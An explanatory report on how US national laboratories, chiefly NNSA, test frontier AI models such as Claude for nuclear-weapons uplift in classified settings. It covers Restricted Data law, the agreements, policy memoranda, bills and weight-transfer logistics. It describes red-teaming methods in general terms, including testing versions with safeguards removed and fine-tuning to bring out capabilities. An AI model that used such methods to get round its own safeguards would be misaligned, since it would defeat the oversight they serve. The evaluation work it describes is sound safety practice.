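# Classified testing of frontier AI models by US national laboratories

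## What classified model testing is and who does it

Classified model testing means placing a company's AI model on a secret government computer system, where experts with security clearances question it on subjects they may not discuss outside classified settings. The best-documented US case concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, began questioning Anthropic's AI model Claude. They wanted to know whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon, or a radiological one, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

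The work became public in November 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and that the pilot would run until February 2025 so that testers could also try the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. It did not disclose the results. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude and that the evaluations were continuing, and it described a filter for nuclear conversations developed from them. Most of the public account therefore comes from the company whose model was being tested, though an NNSA official confirmed the agency's part to Axios.

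An outsider has to work out from this partial record what such a test requires in law, equipment, people and money, and what its results show about a model. They also have to work out how far the arrangement, which began with one company and one kind of weapon, can grow.

### Why a company cannot run the test alone

A tester who asks a model for help with a weapon must judge whether the answer is correct and, if it is, whether it is dangerous. In many fields a company can do this with its own staff or hired experts. If a model writes code for breaking into a computer, the tester can run the code. In chemistry, the data company Scale AI and a government centre built a 600-question test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts curated the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

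A model's answers about nuclear weapons are unusually hard to check because nobody can test a design by building it, and some of the facts that separate a working design from a plausible mistake are secret. A physicist who has never held a clearance may be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. As a result, the AI company may be alarmed by nonsense or miss a remark that only a weapons designer would recognize as important.

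Hiring retired weapons designers would not solve the problem, because they are still bound to secrecy after they leave their jobs. They could not lawfully explain on a company laptop why an answer is wrong. DOE also has a "no comment" policy, which bars people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming the accuracy of classified information that has become public. Marking a model's answers right or wrong for an uncleared audience would come close to such confirmation.

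A company that questioned its own model hard enough might also produce a nuclear secret by accident, because of an unusual feature of American law.

### Restricted Data and other secrets

Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear secrets. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, it covers all data on designing, manufacturing or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to generate energy. It excludes only data that DOE has declassified or has moved to another category by a procedure in the statute.

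Most government secrets are National Security Information, which an authorized official classifies and marks after deciding that its disclosure would harm national security. A president's executive order sets the rules for this, and a later president can rewrite them. Restricted Data is instead defined by a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, and needs no prior decision to be classified. The Department of Energy (DOE) presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until the Director of its Office of Classification determines otherwise. Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The idea predates the statute. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that all atomic-energy information in the wartime Manhattan Project was born classified, and that officials gave little thought to classification principles until they wanted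 to release some of it. According to DOE's *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information*, President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, giving DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, sole authority over Restricted Data.

The rule applies to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data, including private citizens and corporations. How far the government can enforce it against private citizens is unsettled. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified information. It dropped the case later that year, after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

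A language model can combine scattered public facts into a statement that no official has reviewed, and the regulations already allow a compilation to be classified even when its separate parts are harmless. If such a statement appeared on a screen in an ordinary office, the staff would probably not recognise it as classified. If they did, they would have no authorised place to store it. Testing on a classified system avoids the storage problem because the model's output is already in a suitable place.

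*A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010), a Department of Energy (DOE) brochure for people newly cleared to see nuclear information, lists several practical differences between the two systems. Only DOE may make the initial determination that information is Restricted Data or declassify that information. Unlike many other secret documents, those containing Restricted Data never become public automatically with age, and the people who classify them need special training. Another category, Formerly Restricted Data, covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers and storage sites. Despite its name, it is still classified, and DOE shares control of it with the Defense Department.

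Each secret has a level as well as a category. For nuclear information, the level depends on the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: exceptionally grave damage to national security for Top Secret, serious damage for Secret, and undue risk to the common defence for Confidential. A computer must be approved for both the level and the category, so one approved for another agency's Secret documents is not automatically approved for Secret Restricted Data. People also need the matching clearance. For the most sensitive nuclear information, this is DOE's Q clearance, which allows access to Top Secret and Secret Restricted Data for those whose work requires it.

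### The agencies and the laboratories

DOE owns 17 national laboratories. NNSA, a semi-autonomous agency within the department, oversees the three that work on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive parts of American warheads. Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque, engineers most of the other components, such as those that arm and fire the weapon. The three labs employ most of the Americans with the professional knowledge to judge whether a description of a nuclear weapon is right.

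Few of the people who work at the laboratories are civil servants. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and pays contractors to run the laboratories and employ their staff. This practice dates from 1943, when the University of California began managing Los Alamos. Today the contractors are usually companies formed for the purpose. A subsidiary of Honeywell has run Sandia since 2017, and Triad National Security, whose members are the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle, has run Los Alamos since 2018. A "government test" of an AI model may therefore involve federal officials at NNSA, contractor employees at a laboratory, and the company that made the model, each under different rules. Anthropic thanks NNSA and the "DOE national laboratories" for their part in its project but does not name the laboratories.

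In October 2024, a presidential memorandum made NNSA the lead agency for testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, and the public text of its replacement does not mention such tests.

For most other dangers, a company's first contact is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most documents on testing use the name CAISI. The centre's NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence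 (CAISSI)*, describes its task as leading unclassified evaluations of commercial models, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page does not include nuclear weapons in that focus, and it lists DOE among the agencies the centre coordinates with.

CAISI's work partly overlaps with the government's classified work. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for testing in classified environments. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also describes a taskforce through which experts from across government give feedback on the evaluations, and evaluators from other agencies sometimes take part directly. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The National Security Agency (NSA) is mainly responsible for classified tests of hacking ability. Under an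 executive order of June 2026, its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for its lack of outside checks.

### What the testers are looking for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. That level rises over time, so a finding about Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 is weak evidence about a model released two years later. The developer, the company that trains the model and controls its release, is often preparing several successors while the testers are still working.

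An evaluation is a structured test whose results can be scored. In Scale's chemistry test, for example, the company put the same 600 questions to roughly 30 models, and the best model accurately answered about 67 per cent of the questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Evaluations can measure what a model *can* do or what it *will* do. The two may differ widely because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters. CAISI often receives versions with these safeguards weakened or removed so that it can measure what the model can do. Tests of the public version measure how well the safeguards work.

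In red-teaming, a less structured method, experts act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model, changing their approach as they learn how it responds. Anthropic and NNSA both call their joint work "red-teaming" or, more broadly, "evaluation". A red team can find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss, but its results are harder to compare between models because they depend heavily on who did the testing and for how long.

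The danger is called uplift, meaning the help a model adds beyond what a person could already get from other sources. The amount of uplift depends on the baseline. FedScoop defines it as assistance beyond the user's existing knowledge, so a model that repeats a school physics textbook would give a beginner considerable uplift. Compared with what the beginner could find using a library and a search engine, the same answer may provide none. The second baseline is usually more useful for security decisions, since a determined person would have access to those sources anyway.

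Researchers can measure uplift directly with a randomised trial. They assign people by chance to two groups, let only one of them use the model, give both the same task and compare the scores. If 30 per cent succeed with a search engine alone and 45 per cent succeed with the model as well (invented figures), the uplift on that task is 15 percentage points. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners of such studies and found methodological problems at every stage of the work. The government's own guidance is still in draft: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the label NIST now uses.)

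Lawrence Livermore studied a version of the same question long before language models existed. In its Nth Country Experiment, from 1964 to 1967, the laboratory had a few young physicists with no knowledge of weapons secrets try to design a nuclear weapon from public sources, and its experts judged the result credible. The experiment showed that skilled people could make substantial progress without AI, and that assessing their work required experts who knew the secrets.

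### Danger testing, research use and fitness for government work

News reports about AI at the weapons laboratories often conflate activities that have little in common except that they take place in secure facilities. Danger testing examines what harm a member of the public could do with a model that is publicly available or soon will be. Such testing can be useful even if the government does not want to use the model itself, and a highly capable answer is a concern because it suggests the model could help someone cause harm.

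Researchers who use a model for secret research are using it as an ordinary tool, and their aim is to get an excellent answer. Scientists at Los Alamos, for instance, have worked with OpenAI's models on one of the laboratory's supercomputers. In June 2026, NNSA presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its engineers developed with the help of AI, high-performance computing and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). Intelligence and defence agencies also have their own versions of commercial models, including those described in Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025).

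An agency should also test whether a model is fit for the job before relying on it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires that AI in national security work be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no vendor be able to switch it off or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. On the civilian side, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI, according to NIST. A model can do well on a danger test and still fail a fitness test, since one that refuses every question about weapons physics would reassure a nonproliferation official but be of no use to a warhead designer.

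Testing a model for danger is easy to confuse with putting one to use on a classified network, because both involve the same companies and similar equipment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and in June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data that it had set up with the same company. The presence of a model on a laboratory's classified network therefore does not show that anyone there has tested it for danger.

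## The legal authority and the agreements behind the testing

No American law requires a company to let the government test its AI model on nuclear weapons. NNSA could test Claude because Anthropic agreed to it, and because Congress had long ago given the Department of Energy (DOE) broad powers over nuclear research and nuclear secrets. Presidents have issued instructions on applying those powers to AI, but the instructions have not lasted. Since June 2026, no public presidential document has ordered DOE to test commercial models for nuclear risk.

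### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools for evaluating AI, including tools to detect outputs that could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It directed the department to build them as far as funds allowed. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the Commerce Department. Neither provision required companies to give DOE their models. NNSA began working with Anthropic about six months after the order was signed.

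The order also called for a memorandum on national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, divided the testing of commercial models by subject. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, would lead unclassified tests for most dangers except nuclear risk, which went to DOE. The NSA would run classified tests of hacking ability, and separate provisions covered chemical and biological weapons. Companies could decline any of these tests.

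Section 3.3(f)(iii) gave DOE 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to "seek to develop the capability" to test rapidly and systematically whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. DOE was to act mainly through NNSA and work closely with the AI Safety Institute and the NSA. The wording is a little weaker than the parallel instruction to the NSA, which had to develop its capability, rather than seek to develop it, in the same 120 days.

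The assignment required DOE to build and maintain infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and classified information about threats. DOE also had to write automated evaluations, update them regularly, and develop an interface through which human experts could red-team a model. Finally, it had to work out the technical and legal means of moving models into its facilities quickly and securely. The models could be the government's own, a company's proprietary ones, or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

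DOE had to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge and capabilities by 22 April 2025, and no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model "at an appropriate classification level". That condition made the 30-day limit easier to meet, because negotiating with the company, moving the model and getting permission to run it on a secret system all came before the 30 days began. The testers had to examine the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that might bring out abilities the original did not show.

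DOE had to send the President an assessment by 21 July 2025 and at least once a year after that. It had to summarise each evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend whether anything needed correcting, and state whether its scientific methods were adequate. The corrections could include steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. DOE also had to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

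President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but left the memorandum in force for another 16 months, so all three deadlines fell under his administration. Because NSM-25 did not require a public version of the yearly assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether DOE met the deadlines. Anthropic's report in August 2025 that NNSA was still evaluating Claude shows that the work continued, but not whether a new model could be tested in 30 days.

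### What the June 2026 memorandum left out

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security. A single sentence in section 3(f) rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". The table compares DOE's former testing duties with the nearest provisions in the public text of the new memorandum.

| DOE's duty under NSM-25 | Nearest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
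| Develop a capability to test models for nuclear and radiological risk | None |
| Maintain infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including with Restricted Data | A roadmap for secure AI computing facilities and an "AI test range" (section 4(b)) |
| Write automated evaluations and build a red-teaming interface | Joint red-team exercises, as one option in partnerships to protect AI technology (section 4(c)) |
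| Find ways to move outside models into secure facilities | Data and model exchanges for work that several agencies share (section 4(f)) |
| Complete first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model | None |
| Send the President a yearly assessment | None |
| Share results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days | None |

The partial matches serve different purposes. Section 4(b) concerns computing power for the government's own AI work. Two White House offices lead the roadmap in coordination with the Secretary of Energy and others, and the test range depends on funding from Congress. Section 4(c) gave the Secretary of Energy and three other officials until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology from theft. This includes distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. A joint red-team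 exercise under section 4(c) would most naturally test whether an intruder could steal a model. It could in principle include questions about weapons physics, but nothing requires it to.

Section 4(f) directs the Secretary of Energy and the defence and intelligence chiefs to start exchanging data and models across secure networks. Section 4(d) directs DOE to develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. Both sections concern putting AI to use. Section 5(f) directs the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI in national security. It does not mention the Secretary of Energy.

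A classified annex was also due within 90 days under NSPM-11. It could contain a nuclear testing duty, so outsiders can establish only that the public mandate is gone.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate essays by two former officials assessing the change. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Biden sent frontier testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump has brought it in-house and made it a term of government contracts. His account describes tests of whether a model is fit for government work, but Biden had already put testing for nuclear danger inside a national security agency. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change between the two memos. That is plausible for the military's use of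 AI but not for testing models for nuclear danger, because the public text of Trump's memo drops that assignment entirely.

### The powers that remain

A presidential memorandum directs how agencies use powers they already have. Rescinding it ends the duty and deadlines it imposed, but agencies keep those powers, and section 7(a) of NSPM-11 preserves whatever authority they hold by law. DOE can therefore continue testing models after a rescission if its leaders want to.

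The Atomic Energy Act supports this testing. Section 31 directs the Department of Energy to ensure continued nuclear research, including on military uses, and allows it to make contracts for that purpose. Section 33 lets the department do such research for others in its own facilities, and charge them for it, when private facilities are inadequate. That seems to cover a company with no room approved for Restricted Data. But section 33 also requires the work to be appropriate to "the development of energy", a phrase that fits poorly with questioning a chatbot about nuclear weapons. The 1999 law that created NNSA provides stronger support, since it lists nonproliferation and reducing the danger from weapons of mass destruction among the agency's missions.

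None of these provisions gives DOE a right to anyone's model, so in practice a company can refuse to hand its model over. If a model produced Restricted Data, DOE could classify the output and the government could ask a court to stop its publication, as it did in the *Progressive* case. The Act also lets DOE subpoena documents in investigations that help it carry out the Act. Using that power to obtain model weights would be new, and a court might not accept that a trained model is a document.

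DOE can stop testing AI models for nuclear risks as easily as a company can. Without an instruction from the President, this testing has to compete with the laboratories' other work for staff and money, and a Secretary of Energy who lost interest could let it lapse without an announcement.

### The Commerce Department's agreements

In August 2024 CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements made no provision for the public to see the testing and did not include every frontier company.

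The May 2026 agreements extended coverage to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. At the same time, NIST disclosed that it had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, described this as bringing the agreements into line with the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover joint research and evaluations before and after release. NIST's announcement summarises them in a few sentences and does not reproduce their terms.

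The announcement's only clause on classified work is that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". It does not identify an agency, a classification level or a completed classified test. CAISI itself leads *unclassified* evaluations, so the clause most likely means that companies signing with it have agreed in principle to let another agency's evaluators test their models on that agency's classified systems. A nuclear evaluation of a model would still need a system approved for Restricted Data and, very probably, a further agreement with DOE or a laboratory. An agreement with CAISI is therefore not evidence that nuclear specialists have examined a company's models.

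The interagency taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), is the most visible remaining link between those specialists and the companies. When it began in November 2024, its members included DOE and ten national laboratories, and its subjects included nuclear and radiological security. Under NSM-25, CAISI's predecessor was also the government's main channel for telling a developer that a model could seriously harm the public. That rule ended with the memorandum, but the Commerce Secretary has kept CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing.

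The centre's position depends on the White House. In a letter about the centre's work, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June that the White House had reined in the centre as national security concerns grew. Its current name, CAISSI, reflects Trump's September 2026 order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies had still not done so in December.

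### What a company signs

The agreement between Anthropic and NNSA is not public, so its legal form is unknown. DOE and its laboratories can use several standard forms, and the choice affects who pays and who owns the results.

A memorandum of understanding commits the parties to the least. They state what they hope to do together, usually without promising money or work. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes one that the company signed with DOE in December 2025. The memorandum sets up a framework for sharing information on scientific research, such as fusion energy, and leaves each project to a later agreement. By then OpenAI had taken part in an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried out frontier models on problems from their own fields. Such a memorandum could lead to a test of a model's dangerous capabilities,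 but it would not set the terms of that test.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a binding contract for joint work under a 1980 technology-transfer law that Congress later extended to laboratories run by contractors. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay the company, while the company can also contribute money. The company gets an option to license inventions that the laboratory's employees make in the project, and the government keeps the right to use those inventions. The parties can withhold commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years. A CRADA suits a project in which both sides build something, such as a filter for dangerous conversations.

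In a strategic partnership project, DOE's term for work that an outside party pays for, the company would be a customer and would normally cover the full cost. DOE would have to confirm that the work fitted its missions and did not compete unfairly with private firms. This would let a laboratory test a model when NNSA had no budget for it, but the developer would be paying for the evaluation of its own product.

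The government can also pay for the test. NNSA assigns the work to a laboratory under the laboratory's existing management contract, and the company only has to license its model for testing. This arrangement keeps the company furthest from the testers, although its engineers would probably still have to help set up the model.

DOE can sign a memorandum of understanding, but in a CRADA or a customer project the company normally signs with the contractor that runs the laboratory, and DOE has to approve the agreement. A company that wants promises from both the contractor and the federal government has to make sure the documents bind both.

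Custody of the weights is the hardest issue for a developer, because anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it to remove its refusals. The contract has to specify where the copy is stored, who may access it, whether the testers may fine-tune it, and what happens to it when testing ends. A laboratory cannot simply return a drive that has been connected to a classified system, so the company may have to rely on the laboratory to destroy the copy.

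The agreement has to protect both sides' confidential information. The company will want to protect its model's design and any weaknesses the testers find, and federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. DOE has to protect nuclear secrets, and no contract can loosen the Atomic Energy Act's requirements. A company may therefore pay for a test, or even own the rights to its results, without being legally allowed to read them. But the contract can commit the laboratory to providing an unclassified summary or a simple label for each result.

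Ownership matters most for things that remain useful after the test. The laboratory has reason to keep good test questions because they would help it examine the next company's model. A filter built from the findings is more valuable to the developer, which will want to use it in commercial products and perhaps share it with other companies. Patents are a smaller concern, since the Atomic Energy Act forbids them for inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

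Liability is a concern for both sides. If someone stole the weights from a laboratory, the developer's loss could far exceed anything a contractor would agree to cover. The laboratory will not want to be held liable if a model it tested later helps someone cause harm. DOE's standard research agreements disclaim warranties and make the company responsible for claims over products it sells. Under similar terms, a developer could not rely on a favourable test to protect it from such claims.

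The contract should have a separate clause on publication, because without one the public will hear only what both sides are content to release, and each side may benefit from a partial account. A developer would like to announce that its model passed, and an agency may prefer to say nothing. DOE has to review any statement about the results for classified information before release. The contract can set a deadline for that review, and it can prohibit the company from implying an endorsement and the agency from blocking criticism that contains no secrets.

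### Proposals to make testing compulsory

The most developed proposal for compulsory testing at DOE is a Senate bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold for company reporting in Biden's 2023 order. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it before it took effect.

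Every developer of such a system would have to take part and, on request, give DOE the materials it needed, which could include the weights, the underlying code and the training data. Nobody could release a covered system, even as a free download, without meeting these obligations. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

The bill would require DOE to offer standardised, classified tests, use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a formal report. Where feasible, DOE would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. The tests would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. Nuclear weapons would fall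 under weaponisation, but the bill does not name them or give NNSA a role. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under the bill, a developer that took part and gave DOE what it requested could release its model even if the tests went badly. The bill does not define how much a developer must do to count as taking part, so it is unclear whether a release would have to wait for the tests to finish. It also has no rules on custody of weights, liability or the protection of trade secrets, so DOE and developers would still have to negotiate much of what they negotiate now, though developers would be in a weaker position.

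Hawley and Blumenthal present the bill as a way to get information that companies do not volunteer. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes the risks as growing "unchecked and underreported". In an early criticism, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that a duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, is in practice a regulatory scheme, and noted that the bill provides no new money.

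The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, after AI agents had broken into public websites and systems, its sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action on AI until after the November elections, and that Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also found no consensus in Congress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

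*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The draft would give the government the power to act on a bad test result, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not.

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that five leading developers have signed agreements with CAISI, and that developers have let it test unreleased models and often supply versions with weakened safeguards. Testers need that kind of help, and a company compelled by law might hand over only what the statute listed and leave the laboratory to work out how to run it. Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes, which matters because a definition based on computing power could be out of date within a few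 years. Johnson made a broader objection, warning Congress not to "smother American innovation" with burdensome rules.

Compulsion would also create a security risk. In discussing the voluntary scheme for hacking tests under Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service warns that if the government held sensitive details about many models, it would attract attackers. A law that let DOE demand weights, code and training data from every large developer would create a much more valuable target.

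Testing that relies on companies' consent can fail in several ways, according to the Congressional Research Service: major developers may decline to join, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find dangers. The public may also be unable to see what companies have agreed to. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised the month before. Companies are less free to refuse when the government is their customer. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes that include test and evaluation.

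The participation gap in nuclear testing is hard to measure, because only Anthropic's involvement is well documented and other developers may have taken part without saying so. The government's side has been unstable. The 2023 order lasted less than 15 months and NSM-25 less than 20, and neither ended because of any published finding about the tests. A statute would be harder to undo, and Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into defence and intelligence legislation and to fund independent evaluation.

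Congress could also give DOE a lasting duty to test without forcing any company to take part. A July 2024 bill, which never became law, came close to this. According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the bill would have required AI risk evaluation at DOE as part of a wider programme costing $2.4 billion a year for five years, and its obligations fell mainly on the government. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, would place its heaviest obligations on companies and give the department no money to test the models they hand over.

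## Getting a model into a classified facility

A developer that agrees to have its model tested on nuclear topics must get the model onto a computer approved to hold classified nuclear information. The laboratory sets the test's classification level, finds a room and a network approved for that level, and gets permission to run the company's software there. Someone then has to carry in or transmit the weights. Staff check that the copy behaves like the public version, and they control everything that leaves the system throughout the test.

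### Level, room and network

A computer system needs approval for the level and category of the most sensitive item on it. Because a model's answers may be Restricted Data, a cautious laboratory would want approval for that category from the start. It would not want the highest level for everything, because each higher level leaves fewer machines and fewer people allowed to use them.

Testing a model on weapons physics may require a different room from testing it on a foreign government's weapons programme. DOE puts classified work inside guarded zones called limited areas, and a computer that runs overnight usually sits there in a vault-type room, which has a combination lock and an intrusion alarm. The most sensitive intelligence requires a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room that meets the intelligence agencies' standard. A test that uses both kinds of secret information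 needs approval for each.

The network needs an authorisation to operate, which is a federal official's written decision to accept the risk of running a particular system. Engineers describe the system and the information it will hold, pick security controls from a government catalogue, install them and have assessors test them. The controls cover things like who can log in, what the machine records and how staff install updates. The official then weighs the remaining weaknesses against the need for the system. The process often takes months, and a large change to the system can reopen the decision.

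The approval process is hard to apply to AI models. An assessor can read ordinary program code to look for hidden functions, but model weights are billions of numbers with no readable instructions. Approval therefore has to depend on how the model behaves in trials and how tightly the computer running it restricts what it can do.

Some of the Pentagon's practice became public when Anthropic sued the department for labelling the company a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the department test every new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers requests but does not perform or supervise the evaluation. NNSA has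 not published its own procedure. When testing whether a model is dangerous, it could skip the tests of usefulness because no mission depends on the answers, but the computer-security review would be much the same.

### Moving the weights

The best-described delivery of a model to a weapons laboratory was for research. In May 2025, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes, so they fit on a handful of drives.

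Instead of carrying the files in briefcases, a cloud provider can send them from its ordinary network to its classified one through a one-way link, a device that physically cannot send data back. Either way, staff first have to scan the files for malicious code. Files in some older formats for storing weights can run commands on the computer that opens them, while newer formats hold only data.

To check that the files arrived intact, the developer and the laboratory can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short strings derived from a file's contents. The developer calculates a hash before the transfer, and the laboratory calculates one after it. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so if the two match, nothing altered the files on the way. A match does not prove that the developer sent the same version it serves to the public.

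The laboratory also needs serving software, the program that loads the weights onto the chips, sends questions to the model and returns its answers. This software has to work on the laboratory's machines and pass a separate security review. Developers often write it for their own data centres, so their engineers may have to help adapt it.

### Where the model runs

The table compares three ways to host a model for testing. No public document describes testing a model for nuclear dangers on a small isolated server, so the last column is based on how such equipment generally works.

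| | Commercial classified cloud | Laboratory supercomputer | Small isolated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The cloud company stores them for a government customer or its contractor | The laboratory | The laboratory, in one locked room |
| Who maintains the model | The cloud company runs the machines; the developer supplies replacement models | Laboratory computing staff, with the developer's help | A few laboratory staff |
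| How fast a new version arrives | Weeks to months, depending on approval | Months for a first installation | Days to load, if the existing approval covers it |
| What is likely to fail | Approval for the wrong category of secret; a dispute with a supplier | Competition for machine time; software that does not fit | Too little memory; one broken part stops the test |

NNSA's tests of Claude took the first route and used Amazon's Top Secret cloud. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces that cloud to a partnership between Amazon and the intelligence agencies that began in 2013, so the secure data centres existed long before there was demand to run chatbots in them. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so the company hosting the test has a financial interest in the model, though this need not affect a test in which government staff ask the questions.

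New versions can reach a cloud fairly quickly. NNSA's work on Claude 3 Sonnet began a month after the model's public release, though testers may not have had it on the Top Secret system straight away. Axios reported that its successor, released in June 2024, was still on the pilot's agenda in mid-November. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Most of the delay comes from approvals and contracts.

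The developer has little control once the model is in place. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in Pentagon deployments ends with supplying the model. The company cannot see the department's prompts, change the deployed model or shut it down. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. This stability is useful to testers, because if the model changed halfway through a month of questioning, they could not reliably compare early answers with later ones.

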